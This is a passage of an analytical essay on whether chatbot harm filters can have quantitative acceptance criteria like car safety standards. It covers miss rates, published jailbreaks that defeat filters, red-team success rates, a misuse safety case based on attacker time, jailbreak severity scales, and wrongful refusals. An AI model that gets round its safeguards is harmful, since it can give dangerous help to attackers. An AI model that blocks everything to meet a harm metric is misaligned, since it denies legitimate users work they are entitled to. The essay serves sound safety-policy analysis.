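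A chatbot user who is wrongly refused mostly depends on the remedies the company chooses to offer. She can rephrase the request, report the mistake, try another model or, if she qualifies, apply for verified access. One complaint on Vaughan's list is that OpenAI's filter had blocked the verification itself. Her loss is also usually too small to sue over. Someone harmed by a request the filter should have blocked is hardly better off. A company whose network was broken into, for example, would first have to learn that the attacker had used a chatbot, and which one.

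### What pushes the company each way

Customers want fewer false positives. Smy reports that Leapmotor, a Chinese carmaker, recalibrated the assistance systems of its first model in Australia after complaints that they were too sensitive, and that Mitsubishi made the driver monitoring in its Triton pickup less sensitive in 2024. Insurers have the opposite incentive, because they pay for crashes but not for annoyance. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at Thatcham Research, told Which? that a car set to intervene sooner is "inherently more insurable, but also more annoying to drive". The European crash-test programme Euro NCAP used to reward some assistance features just for being present. According to Which?, it decided to add real-world driving to its tests from January 2026 and to consider driver-friendliness, which gives carmakers a reason to reduce false alarms even when customers don't complain.

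For child abuse images, almost all the legal incentives favor reporting. American companies must report apparent abuse material that they find, and the law shields them from most lawsuits over those reports. A company that fails to report faces penalties and scandal, while one that reports an innocent father faces, at worst, bad press. The company's loss from a false positive, $a$ in the formula, is therefore close to zero, so even a company with no ill will towards its users would probably set a very low threshold.

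For chatbot companies, the balance between the two errors seems to change with the news. Ordinarily, refusals lead to complaints and cancelled subscriptions, while successful misuse usually goes unnoticed, so the company mainly notices the false positives. Once somebody publishes a bypass, the miss is public and the company may have to answer to a government. Anthropic tightened its security filters after the export controls of June 2026, and loosened them two months after Fable 5 came back. Better classifiers explain some of that loosening, but the harm each error did to the public had hardly changed over the summer.

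## Can harm classifiers have acceptance criteria?

A carmaker that derives its limits from a tolerable rate of harm, as ISO 21448 suggests, has less room to change its thresholds in response to the news than Anthropic had in the summer of 2026. An AI company could do mostly the same calculation for a chatbot filter, but several of the inputs are much harder to get.

### The derivation for a chatbot filter

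For a filter, the hazardous behaviour is a miss, meaning a harmful answer that reaches the user. The tolerable rate of harm is then the rate of misses multiplied by three probabilities:

$$A_H = R_{miss}\cdot P_{use}\cdot P_{unstopped}\cdot P_{severe}$$

All the values below are invented:

| Quantity | Invented value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| $A_H$ | 0.01 per year | Tolerable rate of mass-casualty attacks that the chatbot helps to cause |
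| $P_{use}$ | 0.001 | The recipient intends harm and is able to use the answer |
| $P_{unstopped}$ | 0.1 | Nothing else stops the attack, such as the police or a wary supplier |
| $P_{severe}$ | 0.1 | The attack kills many people |

The three probabilities multiply to 10⁻⁵, so the filter may let through up to 1,000 harmful answers a year (0.01/10⁻⁵). If the chatbot gets 100 million requests a day, and 40,000 requests a year (about one in a million) ask for serious help with a weapon, the filter may miss up to 2.5% of them.

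An engineer can set a threshold from that. In the bell-curve example, where harmful requests are centred on 2, a filter that catches 97.5% of them also blocks 48% of harmless requests. To catch as many while blocking only 0.05% of harmless requests, the company would need a classifier that centres harmful requests on about 5.25.

The test looks easy too. About 120 harmful requests without a miss would show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 2.5%. The carmaker in the earlier example needed 15,000 hours of driving because testers have to wait for a needless stop to happen, whereas they can write harmful requests at any time.

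The derivation works best for dangerous requests that people make out of curiosity and don't try to disguise. These vary more or less at random, as road scenes do, so a tester can collect a representative sample.

### Attackers look for the misses

The formula for the car's test hours assumes that needless stops occur independently and at a constant rate (a Poisson process), but misses under attack are neither independent nor constant in rate. Suppose that each month there is a 5% chance of somebody publishing a jailbreak that gets every harmful request through, and that the company takes a month to fix it. One such month lets through about 3,300 harmful answers, more than three times the yearly limit. The filter then averages about 2,000 a year, twice the limit, even if it misses nothing in other months. In that case, a three-month trial still has an 86% chance of showing no misses. A published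 jailbreak would probably also attract people who had not tried before, which would make the bad months worse.

The share of recipients who are dangerous also depends on the filter. With the invented numbers, 40 of the 40,000 requests come from people willing and able to use the answer. Suppose the filter stops 99% of requests from people who are only curious but half of these 40, because dangerous people work harder to disguise what they want. It then lets through about 400 harmless requests and 20 dangerous ones. The total of 420 is well within the limit of 1,000, but the 20 dangerous recipients imply 0.2 attacks a year, 20 times the tolerable rate. Putze and colleagues raised the same objection to the car formula.

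Testers do publish miss rates under attack. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming competitions, puts the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical weapon at 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Only the first is below the invented limit of 2.5%. But attackers can try again, and if attempts were independent, someone who made 50 would succeed at least once about 51% of the time against the first model and 95% of the time against the second. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure. That could be because repeated attempts add up or because attackers learn from their failures. Either way, the rate per attempt understates a persistent attacker's chance of success, unless the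 company bans the attacker first.

In a paper of 13 November 2026, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, according to Kumari in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

### The middle factors are barely observable

A carmaker can learn from recorded drives how often another vehicle is close behind, and collisions leave damage, witnesses and police reports. An AI company sees the request but rarely what the user does next. Its closest data on intent is a count of the people it has caught. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but the count doesn't show how many others it missed, how many of the 832 would have carried out an attack, or what would have stopped them. Anthropic also concluded that skill at orchestration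 has replaced technical skill as what separates high-risk from low-risk actors. An estimate of who can use an answer can therefore go out of date quickly.

Acceptance criteria can't be derived from recorded harm either, because the worst kind has no events to count. Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* treats the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack as still to come. After three years without an attack, we could say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below one a year. That bound is 100 times the invented limit, and the models would have changed completely in the meantime.

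### Disagreement about what is harmful

After a near miss on the road, people can usually establish whether a pedestrian was there, but whether an answer was harmful may depend on who asked for it and on what other models can do. In its list of what Fable 5's security filters should block, Anthropic classes penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to break into its network, as high-risk dual use. The company acknowledges that security professionals do this every day and that only context separates legitimate cases from harmful ones. It classes finding a software flaw as high-risk if other widely available models couldn't easily find it, and low-risk if they could. An answer that the filters should have blocked can therefore become acceptable when a competitor releases a new model.

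If two evaluators disagree about one in ten of the 40,000 requests, they dispute 4,000 cases, four times the number of misses the filter is allowed. The same filter could then pass by one evaluator's labels and fail by the other's. The share of violent content that Meta measured on Facebook jumped in 2025, largely because of a change in labelling.

### Nobody has set the tolerable rate

ISO 21448 also leaves $A_H$ to the developer, but a carmaker has a natural baseline in the accident record of human drivers. In AI, the choice of baseline is still an open question, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). The forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, writes that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable requires "inclusive public discourse".

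AI companies have been more precise about the harm they want to prevent than about how often they would accept it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, but no acceptable frequency. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) aims to show that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low", which could mean almost any rate.

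Competitors' existing defences are a more concrete reference point, and a standard based on them would resemble the "as good as existing systems" rationale in ISO 21448. FAR.AI, a research organisation, proposes a minimum standard made up entirely of safeguards that developers already use in production. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes tests in which breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, but Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. The proposed standard would give the weakest services a level to reach, but it couldn't be used to judge whether the strongest are safe enough.

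*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, would have federal agencies define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires, much as they already do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. This would supply the missing authority, but the agencies would set a tolerable rate of harm only if they chose to derive one.

### Refusals rarely injure anyone

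Even if every input were known, the derivation would limit harmful outputs but not wrong refusals. Needless stops and missed pedestrians both injure people, so a carmaker can pick the threshold that causes the fewest injuries in total. A wrong refusal usually just wastes a few minutes of somebody's time, so a criterion that counts only injuries puts no limit on refusals and is most easily met by blocking everything.

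One reply is that refusals can harm people too. Someone who asks a chatbot whether her chest pain is an emergency may wait too long to get care if it refuses to answer. A system administrator who is refused help finding a security flaw may leave it open to attackers. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), firms must weigh the benefits to defenders because many cyber capabilities help both attackers and defenders.

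In the invented example, both errors can be measured in deaths. If the filter wrongly refuses 0.05% of requests, it makes about 18 million wrong refusals a year. If an attack kills 1,000 people on average, the tolerated rate of one attack per 100 years means 10 expected deaths a year. If one wrong refusal in a million led to a death, refusals would cause 18 deaths a year, more than the tolerated attacks. If the rate were one in 100 million, they would cause about one death every five or six years, which would hardly affect the comparison.

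Nobody has measured which figure is closer to the truth, and the answer depends on what people do after a refusal. Most can rephrase the question, try another chatbot or phone a doctor, and falling back to a weaker model probably removes much of the remaining danger. So the reply holds for a few fields, such as emergency medicine and network defence, where a harm criterion could justify a limit on refusals. It doesn't cover students or protein designers, who lose time and money when a model refuses them.

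Cars have a smaller version of the same gap, since a phantom stop on an empty road injures nobody and so falls outside ISO 21448. Putze and colleagues note that ISO 21448 takes its narrow definition of harm from ISO 26262, whereas ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises the writers of safety standards, also includes damage to property. But a needless stop can cause a rear-end collision, and a carmaker can estimate the chance of one. In the earlier example, that estimate gave a limit of one needless stop in 5,000 hours. For most refusals, the chance of injury is so small and uncertain that any limit derived from it would be extremely loose.

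Waymo sets separate targets for collisions and for improper stops. An AI company could likewise combine a harm criterion with a refusal budget like Anthropic's. The company would then have two limits in different units and would still have to decide how strict each should be.

### A safety case based on attackers' effort

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) is the nearest published counterpart to the ISO derivation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. This one measures how much time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards and considers how many attackers would give up, instead of using a miss rate.

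Red-teamers first try to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long it takes them. Another team estimates the time that account bans would add. Experts then estimate the number of attempts per year $a$, the expected damage per successful attempt $D$, the distribution $f(t)$ of the time that novices invest, and the chance of success $p(t)$ after time $t$. The risk that the chatbot adds is

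$$U = aD\left(\int p_{post}(t)\,f(t)\,dt - \int p_{none}(t)\,f(t)\,dt\right),$$

where $p_{post}$ applies to the chatbot with safeguards and $p_{none}$ to a world without it. The red-team results enter through a delay. If a novice makes $Q$ useful requests a day and needs $E(r)$ days to evade the safeguards for $r$ requests, then

$$p_{post}\left(\frac{r}{Q}+E(r)\right) = p_{pre}\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right),$$

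where $p_{pre}$ is the chance of success with an unprotected chatbot. The safeguards leave the novice's prospects the same but make him wait longer for them.

In an invented example, 50 novices a year try to build a weapon. Each has a 10% chance of success if he gets 100 answers from a chatbot, and no chance with fewer. Without safeguards, he gets one answer a day, and 20% of novices persist for the 100 days needed, so an average of one succeeds per year. If safeguards add two days per answer, he needs 300 days, and if only 2% persist that long, expected successes fall to 0.1 a year. If 0.06 a year would be expected without the chatbot, the chatbot adds 0.04.

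The developer multiplies this figure by the damage and compares the result with a threshold $T$. The paper gives no value for $T$, but suggests expected deaths or financial damage per year as possible units. Developers are meant to translate their own qualitative risk levels into numbers.

This approach handles adaptive attackers better than a constant miss rate does, because the red team keeps working after release and can buy jailbreaks on the black market, as a real attacker might. If the estimated risk approaches $T$, the developer has a month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. In a simulation with example inputs, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk above $T$, because novices needed time to use what they learned. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the method suits slow harms and that a month may be too long for fast ones. Some cyberattacks are probably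 fast harms.

The other inputs are still expert guesses. The model assumes a fixed number of attempts per year, although a more capable chatbot might encourage more people to try. It also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so the developer needs a separate argument that the chatbot gives no dangerous help to anyone else. Anthropic put broad biology filters on Fable 5 partly because of well-resourced attackers. The model also doesn't count refused legitimate requests, so a chatbot that refused everything would do very well on it.

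Clymer and colleagues call it a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published in redacted form, is a real document of this type. In it, Anthropic argues that its safeguards against CBRN misuse meet the company's own standard.

### Tiers, grades and prevalence

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses the term "acceptance criteria". A company that signs its safety chapter must explain how it will decide whether each systemic risk, such as help with biological weapons, is acceptable. The company normally defines measurable tiers, mainly of what the model can do, and adds a safety margin, but the Code sets neither. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample framework for an imaginary developer, drawn mainly from the Code. It has steps for identifying,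 analysing and accepting risks, with placeholders for the developer to fill in. Capability tiers help to decide whether a model needs a filter, but they don't determine how often the filter may miss harmful content.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs the AILuminate benchmark, which grades chatbots from Poor to Excellent on how often they give unacceptable answers to hazardous prompts. Most grades compare a system with a reference system. Very Good, for example, means that it did somewhat better than the reference. Only Excellent has an absolute limit, which is that fewer than 0.1% of answers are unacceptable. In MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, three systems were graded Very Good and none reached Excellent. The results don't name the products, so a buyer can't use them to accept or reject one.

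The 0.1% is a share of test prompts, and nothing connects it to a rate of harm. A system that refused every prompt would also get the top grade. In a wider jailbreak test, MLCommons found that all 39 models scored lower under attack than on their ordinary safety ratings. The consortium now measures this drop, which it calls the Resilience Gap, so it doesn't treat the ordinary grade as a guide to what attackers can get a model to produce.

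Social networks come closest to measuring $R_{miss}$ in real use. Meta's prevalence figures and YouTube's similar violative view rate come from samples of what people watched or read, so they include content the filters missed. No law sets a maximum for these rates, and there is no agreed way to convert views of a violent video into injuries.

Sampling works for Meta because violations are common. Meta last reported that violent content made up 0.2% of views on Facebook, so a sample of 10,000 views would contain about 20 views of it. In the invented chatbot, the 1,000 permitted misses amount to about one request in 36 million, so reviewers would have to read about 110 million random chats for a 95% chance of finding one. A company could use a language model to read them, but the model would probably miss some of the same requests as the filter.

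### The jailbreak severity scale

When the US government restricted Fable 5 in June 2026, it had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act", according to Anthropic. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that the Commerce Department issued its directive, the first of its kind, when Anthropic did not immediately fix the reported jailbreak and disable access to the model.

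Anthropic then drafted a severity scale with its partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Evaluators score how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to turn into a working attack, and how easy it is to find. They can raise the resulting level, for instance if no fix is likely soon, but they can't lower it.

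The Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of an industry framework in November 2026. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, describes four very similar criteria, each scored from 0 to 3, and reports that comments are open until 21 December. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, the framework covers attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards and is meant to help developers decide which weaknesses need attention.

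Both scales rate the severity of a single jailbreak after somebody has found it. Neither limits how often jailbreaks of a given severity may occur, which an acceptance criterion would have to do. Civil aviation combines severity ratings with frequency limits. Putze and colleagues describe five severity classes for aircraft failures, with a maximum rate for each of the top three, down to one in a billion hours for catastrophic failures. An AI company could copy this and allow, say, one CJS-3 jailbreak a year and one CJS-4 in 20 years. But the number of jailbreaks found depends on how hard people look, so a company could exceed its limit because it had doubled its rewards for reporting them, or comply simply because it had stopped looking.

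The baseline also changes over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, would have scored high. The same jailbreak scores zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell. This is sensible for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but the baseline includes other companies' models, so as all models improve, a given jailbreak's score falls even if attackers as a group can do more damage.

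The rule would also have favoured Anthropic in June. In the company's own tests, weaker models could find every flaw in Amazon's report, so the bypass would probably have scored zero for capability gain, which ends the scoring at CJS-0. That rating may be right, but the rule's benefit to Anthropic is a good reason to have someone other than the developer do the scoring.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) looks for lessons in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which scores the severity of software flaws, and in later systems such as EPSS. A severity score doesn't include the probability that somebody will exploit a flaw. EPSS uses records of past attacks to estimate that probability for a 30-day period. Nobody has comparable records of jailbreaks that led to attacks, so an EPSS for jailbreaks would have little data to train on.

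### Discipline or false precision

Supporters of numerical criteria can point out that even the invented numbers here were informative. One month with an open jailbreak let through more harmful answers than three years of permitted misses. If the real numbers are roughly similar, a company should spend more on finding and fixing jailbreaks quickly than on cutting its ordinary miss rate from 2.5% to 2%. A company that published its inputs would also have to defend them. Critics could then dispute whether one recipient in 1,000 is dangerous, which is more useful than disputing whether a risk is "tolerably low". A limit fixed before release is also harder to loosen quietly when customers complain. Clymer and colleagues believe that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none.

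The opposing view is that the result would look far more exact than it is. If each of the three middle probabilities is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and the errors are independent, their product is uncertain by a factor of about 54. The permitted number of misses could then be anywhere from 19 to 54,000 a year. At the low end, the filter must catch 99.95% of the 40,000 harmful requests, while at the high end all of them could get through and the chatbot would need no filter. A company could choose inputs from these ranges to justify almost any threshold it already preferred. Always choosing the most cautious inputs wouldn't solve the problem, since Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. Carmakers can also choose inputs that suit them, but field data keep the ranges narrower.

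The objection is much weaker for quantities that a company can measure, such as the hours of skilled work needed to find a universal jailbreak, the days needed to fix one, and the share of harmless medical questions that the filter refuses. Measuring these doesn't require guessing strangers' intentions, and outside testers could check most of them. In ISO 21448's terms, though, they would be validation targets not based on any acceptance criterion, so a company could meet them all without anybody having decided how much harm is tolerable.
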